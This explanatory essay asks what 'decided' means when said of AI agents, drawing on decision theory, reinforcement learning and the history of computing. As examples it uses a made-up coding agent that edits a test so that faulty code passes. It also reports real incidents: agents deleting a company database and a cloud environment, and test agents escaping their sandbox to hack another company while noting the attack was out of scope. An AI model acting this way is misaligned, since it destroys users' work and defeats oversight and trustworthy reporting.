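# Whether an AI agent can be said to decide: what decision theory, automated decision-making and philosophy each mean by the word

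## What are people disagreeing about when they say that an AI agent decided?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages, with little or no human direction between actions. Engineers, executives and journalists often write that such a system "decided" to do something. Critics reply that software only computes. Defenders of the word answer that specialists in decision theory, control engineering and administrative law have long spoken of systems that decide, without crediting them with minds. The two sides disagree largely because people use "decided" to make several different claims.

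Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the one its author expected. The agent can repair the code, edit the test so that the wrong result counts as right, or ask the programmer what she wants. It edits the test. A colleague later investigates and writes in his report that the agent "decided" to edit the test.

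The case is made up, but sentences like the colleague's are in print. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) wrote that a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a mismatch of login credentials and "decided, on its own accord," to resolve the problem. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the database in nine seconds with a single request to the company's cloud provider. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) wrote that a coding tool at Amazon "decided to" delete and recreate a cloud environment, which set off a 13-hour outage.

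### What happens when the agent edits the test

Agents of this kind are built around a language model, a program that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again produces sentences. Some of the output consists of tool calls, written in a fixed format that a second program, the harness, reads as instructions, for instance to open a file or run a command. The harness supplies the model's prompt, executes the tool calls and feeds the results back as new text. It can also block or repeat a call. The model and harness running together in this loop make up a language-model agent.

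Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* reduces an AI agent to "running tool calls in a loop". The Associated Press style guide now defines an agent by its purpose, as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*).

In the example, the model receives the programmer's request and the error message from the failing test. It outputs a tool call that opens the test file, and the harness returns the file's contents. A second call replaces the expected value with the value the faulty code produces. The harness runs the test again, the test passes, and the model outputs a closing message. This account covers the steps an ordinary log would record, and it does not use the word "decided". People disagree about what the colleague adds by using it.

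People who say that an AI agent decided are often accused of anthropomorphism, which Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* defines as giving human traits such as intent, emotion or desire to something that is not human. The word "agent" invites the same charge. In decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), an agent is anything that takes in information and outputs actions. In ordinary speech, it is someone who acts for reasons or on another person's behalf. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the report of a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, writes that in public and even scientific discussion, people shift between these vocabularies and start to speak of "decisions", "choices" and "intentions".

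### Four senses of "decided"

The colleague's sentence can carry at least four claims. The labels for them are this reference's own.

In the selection sense, "decided" means only that the system's process settled which of several available actions it took. In the example, the agent decided in this sense if repairing, editing and asking were all available and the model and harness selected editing. It did not decide if the harness had locked every file except the test and offered no way to message the programmer, because only editing was then available. It also did not decide if the programmer's prompt had told it to change the expected value, or if the harness had shown her the three options and she had clicked on one.

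This standard is low, but some things fail it. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton compare a robotic vacuum cleaner that turns itself on and off as the dust level varies with a particle of dust that draughts blow around the same room. The two may follow similar paths, but only the vacuum uses outside input and its own internal resources to get a task done. Chai and Railton define decision-making as the capacity to select and start a behaviour by its relative expected value "or other criteria", so a system that selects without comparing results could also qualify.

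In the evaluation sense, "decided" means that the system compared the options by their expected results and acted on the comparison. Decision theory gives this comparison an exact form. On this reading, the agent edited the test because editing ranked highest by some standard, perhaps as the quickest way to get a passing result. The claim would be false if training had made test edits so common a continuation of that kind of error message that the model would output one whatever the consequences, though the selection claim would still be true. One way to check is to change the consequences by running the task again with a note in the prompt that reviewers reject every change to the test file. If the agent edits tests just as often, a comparison of results is probably not driving the edits, though the system might instead be comparing results badly.

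Writers easily slip into this second claim. Huang first says that Amazon's tool "decided", then that nobody had authorized it "to judge" that deleting and recreating the environment was the right fix. To judge that a fix is right is to evaluate it. The outage is good evidence that the tool took the action, but very weak evidence that it judged anything.

In the commitment sense, "decided" means that the system formed an intention, a state of being settled on doing something, which then guides its later conduct. If the agent had settled on getting the test through by altering it, its later steps should show this. If the harness rejected the first edit, the agent would look for another way to make the same change. It would also bring other files into line with the altered test, and it would not reconsider repairing the code without some new reason. The claim is false if no such intention carries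 over and each new step depends only on what the latest error message makes likely, with a repair as probable as a second edit. Chai and Railton list planning, which they describe as carrying out sequences of actions over time, as a capacity separate from decision-making. The philosopher Jeff Sebo makes a similar distinction in the symposium that Facal records. His "minimal" agency covers goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, and only his next level, "intentional" agency, adds beliefs, desires and intentions.

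In the last sense, accountability, the decider is the one who must answer for the outcome. The colleague's report then means that the agent owes the programmer an explanation. The report is false if that duty falls on the programmer who set the task, on her employer or on the company that sells the agent. Inspecting the model would not show who has the duty, because that depends on what people owe one another. This sense can also apply when the others don't. For example, a manager who signs an approval without reading it must answer for it despite having compared nothing.

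### How speakers talk past each other

An engineer who has read the log says that the agent decided to edit the test, meaning that neither the prompt nor the harness forced the edit. A critic replies that it didn't decide, because language models have no intentions. Both may be right, because she is using "decided" in the selection sense and he is using it in the commitment sense. They would have a real disagreement if he showed from the harness settings that the agent could change only the test file, or if she added that the agent was committed to hiding the bug.

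Listeners, as well as speakers, can take the metaphor literally. At the same symposium, the computer scientist Audrey Durand observed that her field has always borrowed human words, such as "training", without much harm. But she worries that systems now behave enough like people for audiences to take "wanting", "thinking" and "deciding" as claims about how the systems work.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested a remedy for this in 1976, when he complained about researchers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to name it "G0034" and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding (quoted in Bender and Inie, 2026, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*). If the colleague had been required to write that the agent "performed G0034 on the test file", he would have had to spell out any further claim he had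 in mind.

News organisations have begun to set rules for such verbs. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), the Associated Press warned journalists in September 2026 that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The list does not include "decide", which in the selection sense is similar to acting autonomously, a description the agency's style guide allows, but in the commitment sense is close to wanting, which the warning rules out.

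A speaker's use of the verb also tells us little about what they believe. Macrine (2026) points out in *The Embodied Hijack* that people describe language models as knowing, deciding or wanting even when they know that the systems have no inner life. She proposes that only living beings could converse fluently and responsively throughout human evolution, so people react to such conversation as a sign of agency whatever they think about the system. This is a hypothesis, and her prediction that the reaction will depend on a system's signals rather than the user's beliefs still needs testing.

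### An exchange from 2026

The dispute flared up over an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 29 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account for general readers that called groups of agents "civilizations" and said that individual agents "wanted" and "discovered" things. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, traces the argument that followed and finds that people's employers did not predict which side they took.

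In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio attacks the use of human vocabulary for AI agents. He points out that the 1,200 agents in the reports were one model run 1,200 times. OpenAI had switched off the model's safety mechanisms, and no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 test tasks. It had also left a route to the internet open through the software that fetched code packages for the agents. Salvaggio quotes one agent's text, which noted that the attack lay outside the intended scope and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He takes this as a path through language that training had rewarded, with no mind behind it, though it reads much like a person weighing one point against and two points for, then resolving to go on. He attributes the decisions to OpenAI, whose staff built the model, removed the safeguards and let it run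 without monitoring.

Goedecke (2026) answered him on September 9 in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. Goedecke writes that the facts fit either description of the agents, as having "decided to work together to accomplish their goals" or as algorithms that training had conditioned to take certain actions. He prefers the first because it predicts more. Someone who pictured the agents as roughly human-like would have expected cooperation, a division between planners and executors, and some refusals to join in, whereas someone who pictured a program would need a new theory for each. He denies that this commits him to any claim about inner states. People say that the chess program Stockfish made a move because it is trying to protect its king, without supposing that it thinks. He also holds OpenAI responsible, whichever description is right.

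Salvaggio and Goedecke disagree less than their titles suggest. In the accountability sense, they agree that OpenAI decided. Salvaggio also writes that nobody sat at a computer and gave the order to hack Hugging Face, which comes close to granting that the agents decided in the selection sense. He denies that the agents have minds, but Goedecke's argument does not require them to. They still disagree about whether human terms are better than mechanical ones for predicting what such systems do. Goedecke's evidence that they are is mostly behaviour he lists after the event. He also remarks in a footnote that anyone who expects a "stochastic parrot" (a dismissive name for a system that recombines its training text) to act as humans would, because it learned from human text, already agrees with him. If so, a good part of the remaining disagreement is also about wording.

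### Coherent and true

The objection that an AI agent cannot decide combines two questions. The first is whether it is coherent to say that an agent decided, meaning that this could be true of such a system at all. The second is whether it is true in a given case. If the harness had locked every file except the test and left the agent no way to ask, the colleague's report would be coherent in the selection sense, but false. Anyone with access to the harness settings could discover that it was false.

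Critics of the stronger senses are answering different questions. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that current language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that behaving like an agent does not show that a system has the underlying capacities. This is a claim about what is true of existing systems, and evidence about their internal workings could in principle count for or against it.

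Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life, and that this is bound up with holding one another to account. They call the view of agency as an individual property of an AI model "incoherent". On their view, measuring a model's parameters could not reveal agency, just as analysing a banknote's ink could not reveal that it is legal tender. They discuss agency in general rather than the verb "decide", but their argument also applies to the commitment sense for anyone who thinks of an intention as a property located in the model. It does not make the accountability sense incoherent. If a community came to treat an AI system as answerable for what it did, then on their view the statement that it decided could become true in that community without any change to the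 system.

Whether someone thinks the sentence is false or incoherent affects what evidence could change their mind. Someone who thinks it is merely false should be able to name a result that would do so, such as an agent that kept to its plan across many blocked attempts for reasons traceable inside the model. Such experiments are irrelevant to someone who thinks it is incoherent, and the argument has to be about concepts. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's reply to Patel, which Axios quotes, could fit either view. He said that agents do what their code tells them, as water finds its way down a slope. He may have meant that these agents in fact compared nothing and planned nothing, which tests could help settle. Or he may have meant that following a program rules out deciding. In that case no program could ever decide, and he would need to explain why human decisions still count as decisions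 when they too have causes, though of another kind. Sebo's warning at the symposium also applies here. He said that biology, upbringing and other outside influences shape human beings too, and that a standard for AI should not be stricter than the one people apply to themselves.

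## What does "the agent decides" mean in decision theory and reinforcement learning?

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, a decision is one of a set of available actions, and anything that selects one by following a rule counts as deciding. The statistician Abraham Wald gave this idea a general form in a June 1949 article and a 1950 book, both titled *Statistical Decision Functions*.

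Take a made-up bank whose software must allow or block each card payment. In the notation that statisticians now use, the problem has five parts:

- The observation x is what the software can see, such as the amount, the shop and the time of day.
- The unknown state θ is whether the payment is fraudulent or genuine.
- The actions a are to allow the payment or to block it.
- The loss L(θ,a) is what the bank loses by taking action a when θ is the true state. Allowing a fraud costs 200 and blocking a genuine payment costs 5. The other two combinations cost nothing.
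- The decision rule δ(x) gives an action for every observation the software might receive.

The risk of a rule δ, written R(θ,δ), is its expected loss when θ is the true state. Suppose a rule blocks 90% of frauds and 3% of genuine payments. Its risk is 20 per fraudulent payment (10% of 200) and 0.15 per genuine one (3% of 5). Wald calls one rule "uniformly better" than another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Often neither of two rules is uniformly better, because the stricter one catches more frauds but also blocks more genuine payments. If the bank knows how common fraud is, it can weight the two risks by those frequencies and choose the rule with the lowest average risk, which Wald calls a Bayes solution.

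The software estimates p, the probability that a payment is fraudulent given what it has observed, and compares the expected losses. Allowing the payment costs 200p on average and blocking it costs 5(1 − p), so blocking is cheaper when p is above 5/205, or about 0.024.

| Estimated probability of fraud | Expected loss from allowing | Expected loss from blocking | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 × 200 = 4.00 | 0.98 × 5 = 4.90 | Allow |
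| 0.03 | 0.03 × 200 = 6.00 | 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 | Block |

Wald also counts choosing to gather more evidence as a decision, with its own cost. If the bank could text the customer at a cost of 1 and always got a truthful answer, texting would cut the expected loss at p = 0.03 from 4.85 to 1. He also allows randomised rules, which give each action a probability and let a chance mechanism pick one. On his definition, a system that draws lots still follows a decision rule, as long as the rule fixes the odds.

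### "Decided to" and "decided that"

At p = 0.03, the software blocks a payment that is 97% likely to be genuine. It has decided to block the payment, but it would be misleading to say it decided that the payment was fraudulent.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman based a philosophy of science on this difference. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, Neyman (1957) argues that scientists who accept a hypothesis at the end of a study are choosing how to act. One of his examples is a mouse-breeding analysis by his rival Ronald Fisher. The coat colours in the litters differed from the expected proportions by an amount that chance alone would produce in fewer than one experiment in a hundred, and Fisher concluded that the differences were "not fortuitous". Neyman replies that this does not follow, because chance does occasionally produce such results. In Neyman's view,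 Fisher took a "calculated risk" and resolved to behave from then on as if the differences were real.

Neyman adds that people sometimes act against what they believe. He is firmly convinced that his holiday flight will not crash, yet he buys accident insurance because of the consequences a crash would have. An action therefore depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on belief.

The mathematics does not require this view. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, the philosopher Isaac Levi defends the ordinary notion of belief and argues that scientists can use the same statistical procedures without reducing "accepting a hypothesis" to acting on it. The behavioural account is enough for the payment software, because blocking a payment is an action whatever anyone believes.

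Neyman calls the last step of research "an act of will", but in his mathematics that act becomes a function, a = f(X), which assigns an action to every possible set of observations. Once someone has adopted the function, a clerk or a computer can apply it with no further act of will. Wald likewise writes that the experimenter chooses the decision function, and he reserves the term "inductive behavior" for adopting it. So the early theory only partly supports those who cite it on behalf of AI agents, because it treats the output of a rule as a decision but the person who chose the rule as the decider.

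### Expected utility

The bank measured its losses in money, but many choices have no price attached. Decision theorists instead use utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome it might have, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(outcome of a in state s)

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how such numbers could be derived from an agent's preferences. They considered an agent that ranks lotteries, such as a 10% chance of one prize against a certainty of another. They assumed that the ranking covers every pair of lotteries and never runs in a circle. They also assumed that small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes their order. Under these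 assumptions, the agent has a utility function and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so doubling both of the bank's losses, for instance, would not change any decision to block or approve.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage started instead from preferences among actions whose results depend on unknown facts. With a longer list of conditions, he derived both a utility function and a set of probabilities from those preferences alone.

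These theorems describe consistent choosers, and people are not always consistent. In a case from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No single utility function for money yields both preferences. These people still decide, so an agent can decide without meeting the theorems' conditions. Researchers have run similar consistency tests on language models, but the results alone would not show whether a model decides.

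### Decisions in sequence

A bank deals with the same customers repeatedly, so blocking a payment today can affect its business next year. Reinforcement learning models such problems as Markov decision processes. A process has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′|s,a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and a numerical reward r(s,a). The aim is to maximise reward over time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking each action in each state, so it is Wald's randomised rule applied at every step.

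The value V(s) of a state is the most reward that an agent can expect to collect from there onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The best action is the one with the largest sum in brackets. Suppose that one in ten of the bank's genuine customers closes the account after a blocked payment, and that a lost account is worth 60 in discounted future business. Blocking a genuine payment then costs 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11, and the cut-off rises from 0.024 to 11/211, or about 0.052. At p = 0.03, the expected loss from allowing the payment is still 6, but the expected loss from blocking it is now 10.67, so the software should allow the payment it blocked before.

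Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines an agent in reinforcement learning as "the entity that uses a policy to maximize the expected return", where the return is the reward added up over time. The definition does not specify when the maximising happens. A training algorithm may make millions of small adjustments that raise the policy's expected return. The finished policy may then be a table or a neural network that turns a state into an action without computing what any other action would bring. In that case, a comparison of results during training may explain the policy, but the agent makes no such comparison when it acts.

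The same glossary entry defines "agent" separately for generative AI, as software that can reason about a user's inputs to plan and execute actions on the user's behalf. This definition requires much more than a policy. Someone who argues that language-model agents decide because every reinforcement-learning agent does has shown only that they have a policy, not that they reason or plan.

### What the disciplines share

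Several fields arrived at this picture under different names. Psychologists describe an organism that receives stimuli from its environment and sends back responses, and control engineers describe a controller that receives the state of a "plant" and sends it control signals. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, looks for what these descriptions have in common. He settles on an agent that receives observations and rewards from a world and sends actions to it. He prefers "observation" to "sensation" because it avoids arguments about whether a machine can have sensations.

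Inside the agent, Sutton places four components:

- Perception condenses past observations and actions into a summary of the present situation.
- The reactive policy turns that summary into an action, quickly.
- The value function estimates how much reward will follow.
- The transition model predicts what state each action would lead to.

An agent that has all four components can simulate the effects of several actions, rate the predicted results with its value function and adjust its policy to favour the better actions. Sutton calls this planning and says "reason" may also be a suitable word, but he adds that few agents have all four fully developed. Perception and a reactive policy are enough for an agent to decide in the selection sense. The value function and transition model are one way to make the comparison that the evaluation sense requires.

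The selection sense requires so little that even a thermostat meets it. According to Sutton, a decision maker acts with some autonomy, is sensitive to its input and has a purposeful effect on its future input. A thermostat runs unattended, responds to the temperature and changes the temperature it will measure later. It is debatable whether that effect is purposeful, since the householder supplied the purpose by setting the dial to 19 degrees. But the thermostat still selects between two options, because its mechanism determines whether the heating is on or off.

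A thermostat, however, does not compare options. If an electrician wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would turn the air conditioner on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder still. A controller that kept an up-to-date model of what its actions do would stop doing this. Saying that a thermostat decides is therefore true but not very informative in the selection sense, and false in the evaluation sense.

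### Two programs with the same behaviour

Suppose an engineer at the bank rewrites the payment software. The old program, the calculator, stores the losses 200 and 5, multiplies them by the probabilities and takes the action with the lower expected loss. The new one, the threshold program, blocks a payment if p is above 5/205 and otherwise allows it. Given the same estimates of p, the two programs block the same payments.

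Both programs decide in the selection sense. Whether both decide in the evaluation sense depends on what utilities and probabilities in decision theory describe. On the as-if reading, they only summarise behaviour and need not exist inside the agent. A system then minimises expected loss if its actions fit a certain pattern, and the actions of both programs do. On the realist reading, utilities and beliefs are real states that cause the agent's choices. The calculator contains numbers that cause its choices in this way. The threshold program has an estimate of p but no losses, and it doesn't compare expected losses because the engineer already did so when she worked out the threshold of 5/205.

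Economists and philosophers have had the same argument about people. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the two positions behaviourism and mentalism, and they defend mentalism. They argue that economists should accept that preferences and beliefs exist because their best theories of choice need them, just as physicists accept that electrons exist although nobody can observe one directly. Economists' evidence has mostly been people's choices, but their theories can be about more than those choices, in the same way that archaeologists study broken pots to learn about the people who used them.

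This argument doesn't support the claim that the threshold program has preferences about losses. Researchers have to infer what lies behind a person's choice, but they can read a short program's code, and a full account of the threshold program's behaviour doesn't need to mention losses. Dietrich and List borrow a distinction between "paramorphic" models of a decision maker, which correctly describe the choices but not the process that produces them, and "homeomorphic" models, which correctly describe both. Expected-loss minimisation is a paramorphic model of the threshold program and a homeomorphic model of the calculator.

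The two programs also behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the cost of an allowed fraud doubles to 400, and the bank updates its record of losses. The calculator reads the new figure, so its cut-off falls to 5/405, or about 0.012. At p = 0.02 it now blocks the payment, because allowing it has an expected loss of 8 and blocking it still has one of 4.90. The threshold program keeps allowing the payment until someone changes its cut-off. Neyman objected to a similarly fixed cut-off in Fisher's practice of rejecting a hypothesis whenever the chance of so large a departure from it fell below 1%. He thought this much too automatic, since the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

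A defender of the as-if reading can answer that this is still only a difference in behaviour. The calculator fits the expected-loss pattern in more situations, and we can say that without describing how it works inside. The engineer could also give the threshold program a table of cut-offs for every pair of losses the bank might record. The program would then match the calculator in those situations too, and only someone who inspected the code could tell them apart.

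Specialists still disagree about which reading to adopt. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how agents choose, but that advising them how to choose requires the behaviouristic one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists, arguing that even people who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in decision-theoretic models behaviourally.

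Someone reporting on a machine can choose between the readings according to what they want to claim. The as-if reading is enough for a customer who wants to know which payments will go through, and it works equally well for both programs. But "the system compared the options" describes a process. If fitting the pattern were enough to make that sentence true, it would be true of the threshold program too, and we would learn nothing about how a system works from hearing that it decides in the evaluation sense.

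### Does everything maximise something?

Another objection to the as-if reading is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that an agent acts as if it maximises one tells us nothing about the agent. Suppose a program blocks payments according to no sensible plan. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of what it did and 0 to every other history, the program has maximised its utility. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) acknowledges that expected utility "can trivially describe any behavior" if it applies to whole histories of actions.

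But refusing all fine-grained descriptions would be too strict. Dietrich and List discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest picks the medium-sized apple when the host offers a large, a medium and a small one. When only the medium and small apples are left, the guest picks the small one. No single ranking of apples by size fits both choices, because the guest chooses medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. But the guest is politely avoiding the largest apple on offer, and the choices make sense once "taking the largest" counts as part of the outcome. Dietrich and List point out that other explanations, such as a wish for the host's approval, would fit the same choices, and that we need further evidence to pick between them. That evidence might be what the guest says, or what he does when nobody is watching.

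The reply to the objection is to fix the options and outcomes before looking at the behaviour. For the payment software, suppose the only outcomes that matter are allowing a fraud, with loss F, and blocking a genuine payment, with loss G, where both losses are positive and constant. Suppose also that a program blocks at p = 0.02 and allows at p = 0.03. If it minimises expected loss, blocking requires 0.02F to be at least 0.98G, so F is at least 49 times G. Allowing requires 0.03F to be no more than 0.97G, so F is at most about 32 times G. No pair of losses satisfies both conditions. With the outcomes fixed, the claim that the program minimises expected loss rules out some behaviour, so tests can show it to be false.

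*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this reply into a measurement. Its method takes a utility function, works out how a system optimising it would be expected to behave, allowing for some randomness, and scores how well this predicts what the system does. The approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating something as having goals is justified when it helps to predict the thing's behaviour. The thermostat would score well for a utility function that rewards keeping the room near 19 degrees, provided that it could have behaved otherwise.

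That proviso matters because, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, definitions based on behaviour are too permissive without further conditions. Its example is a stone that cannot move. Whatever goal we assign to the stone, its behaviour is the best it could do, but also indistinguishable from random behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the 2024 measure may already exclude a stone said to crave cheese, because it never counts a system as directed towards something the system cannot affect. The selection sense also excludes the stone, because a stone that cannot move has only one option.

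### What the formalism leaves out

A decision rule needs only a set of possible inputs, a set of actions and a mapping, possibly random, from inputs to actions. Ranking the actions also requires losses, utilities or rewards, and usually probabilities. The theory applies regardless of what the system is made of or whether it is aware of anything.

Even the realist reading leaves out consciousness. Dietrich and List hold that a preference is, at least in part, a state that plays a certain role, such as moving the agent to act. They set aside what it feels like to have one. So the calculator may feel nothing when it blocks a payment and still compare losses, and comparing losses doesn't show that it feels anything.

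Intention in the commitment sense is also absent. In a Markov decision process, the present state contains everything that matters for the next action, so an agent that follows the best policy can choose each action from the current state alone, without having settled on anything beforehand. A designer could represent a commitment by adding "has started plan B" to the state description, but the formalism doesn't require one.

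In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2016) examines a small learning program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the arrows at first mean nothing to the program. Rewards for successful blocks gradually change the probabilities that connect each arrow to a move. Räz stresses that the program contains no representation of reasons or intentions, yet he counts it as an agent in a thin sense. He requires an agent to "own" the mechanism behind its actions, and he thinks it can acquire ownership only by learning. By that standard, the bank's threshold program has no control of its own, because an engineer typed in the cut-off. A program that had found its cut-off through trial and error would have a better claim to control, even if the cut-off were the same.

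Owning a mechanism in this sense is not the same as having to answer for what it does. Wald treats the loss function as "a datum of the problem", so his theory applies only after someone has supplied the losses. In the example, somebody at the bank judged the loss from blocking an honest customer to be 5. If the true loss to a customer stranded abroad without money is nearer 500, the software may still have minimised expected loss using the figure it was given. The theory can show that the block followed from the figure of 5, but not who should answer for that figure.

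## How long have people said that machines decide, and did they mean it literally?

People have applied "decide" to mechanical procedures since at least the 1920s, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Some specialists took care to rule out any suggestion of a mind, but others, including two founders of AI research, believed that machines could think and chose their words accordingly. Defenders of "the agent decided" are therefore only partly right when they say, as they often do, that specialists never meant the word to suggest a mind.

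### The decision problem and the choice machine

In logic, to decide a question is to settle it. A central problem in the logic of the 1920s, the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), was to find a general process for determining whether any given formula of a certain logical system is provable. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed that no such process exists, because no machine could correctly report for every formula whether it is provable. Logicians still call a question "decidable" if some mechanical procedure can always answer it.

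Such a procedure decides *that* a formula is provable rather than deciding *to* do something, so the decision problem is a poor precedent for saying that an agent decided to edit a file.

Turing calls picking between possible moves "choice", and he leaves it to a person. His machines have a finite number of internal conditions and read one symbol at a time from a paper tape. In an automatic machine, the condition and symbol together determine the next move. In a choice machine, the condition and symbol sometimes allow several moves, and the machine stops until an outside operator makes an "arbitrary choice". Turing thought choice machines would suit work with axioms, where a proof can often continue in more than one way.

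In a footnote, he explains how to do without the operator. If every choice is between 0 and 1, a string of digits describes all the choices in a proof. Putting a 1 in front of the string turns it into a binary number, so the choices 1 and 0 become 110, which is 6. An automatic machine can then carry out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on. Because it works through all the options, it will eventually reach every proof that an operator could have found, and nobody has to choose between them.

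In Turing's vocabulary, the machine that runs unaided makes no choices. Later writers have been less strict. *Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a choice machine's next state depends on the "decision" of an external device or operator, so a device can do what Turing assigned to a person.

Turing also signalled that his mental words were figures of speech. He wrote that the machine is, "so to speak", directly aware of only the symbol under the reading head, and he put "seen" in quotation marks. The "computer" in his paper is a person doing calculations, and only this person has a "state of mind". Turing replaced even that state of mind with a written note, by imagining that the person stops after every step and leaves instructions for how to continue.

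By 1950 Turing was less guarded. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

### Circuits, tables and managers

Early computer engineers used "decision element" for a circuit that performs a logical operation, such as one that outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Programmers drew flow charts in which a diamond marked a "decision", a point where the program takes one path or another depending on a test. Neither group made any claim about minds, and their readers could see from the diagram what the word meant.

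People began using decision tables in the late 1950s to write down business rules. A wholesaler's table might have one row for whether an order is within the customer's credit limit and another for whether the customer has paid on time. Each combination of answers has its own column, with an action at the bottom, such as shipping the order or referring it to a manager. A program using the table finds the matching column and takes that action. If deciding means weighing one action against another, the person who filled in the table did the deciding beforehand, as with Wald's decision functions.

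Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who helped to found AI research, gave "decision" its clearest early definition. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he noted that "choice" and "decision" usually suggest conscious deliberation, and he explicitly dropped that condition. For his purposes, a person selects an action whenever taking it means forgoing others. One of his examples is a typist whose finger hits a key by reflex. This is very close to the selection sense of "decided". But Simon was writing about people in organisations, and he was arguing that much human deciding involves no deliberation, not that machines decide.

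In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon distinguished "programmed" decisions, such as reordering office supplies, for which an organisation has a routine procedure, from "nonprogrammed" ones, which are too new or too important for a routine. He borrowed "program" from computing, but a clerk could make a programmed decision as easily as a machine could. The phrase would make no sense if following a program ruled out deciding, so the idea that the two are compatible is at least as old as Simon's book.

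Simon's use of the word did involve claims about minds, however. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. In a passage that The New York Review of Books reprinted 25 years later, they predicted that in the "visible future" such machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". So when Simon said that a computer makes decisions, he probably meant it as literally as when he said it of a manager, but he used the word in a sense that requires less thought than the ordinary one.

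Other writers compared machines with minds more openly. Newspapers called the first electronic computers "electronic brains". In 1946 the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object that the phrase would make lay readers believe a machine could think for itself. In his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, Edmund Berkeley argued that a machine can think because it can calculate, conclude and choose. People who now defend saying that machines decide say that nobody needs to infer a mind from the ability to choose.

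### Agents that request decisions

"Agent" became a standard term in AI in the 1990s. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) around it. They defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving and acting, which does not require it to have a mind. They called the notion "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. In later editions, they noted that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

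Programmers have also written the word into their software. Unity, which makes tools for building video games, offers a toolkit for training game characters by reinforcement learning. The toolkit's agents have a function named `RequestDecision()`. When a character's code calls this function, the software collects the character's observations and passes them to a policy. According to the documentation, "the Policy makes a decision", and the software returns the resulting action to the character. If the developer sets a decision interval of five steps, the character repeats the same action until the next decision.

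In Unity's scheme, the agent requests a decision and the policy makes it. The policy can be a trained network, or a developer can tick a box to make the agent use a hand-written rule instead. The documentation also describes agents that "commit to an action" for a variable number of steps. This may mean only that the software will not request another decision until the action is finished, although the wording resembles the commitment sense. Unity leaves open whether its agents have minds, and developers can use the toolkit without considering the question.

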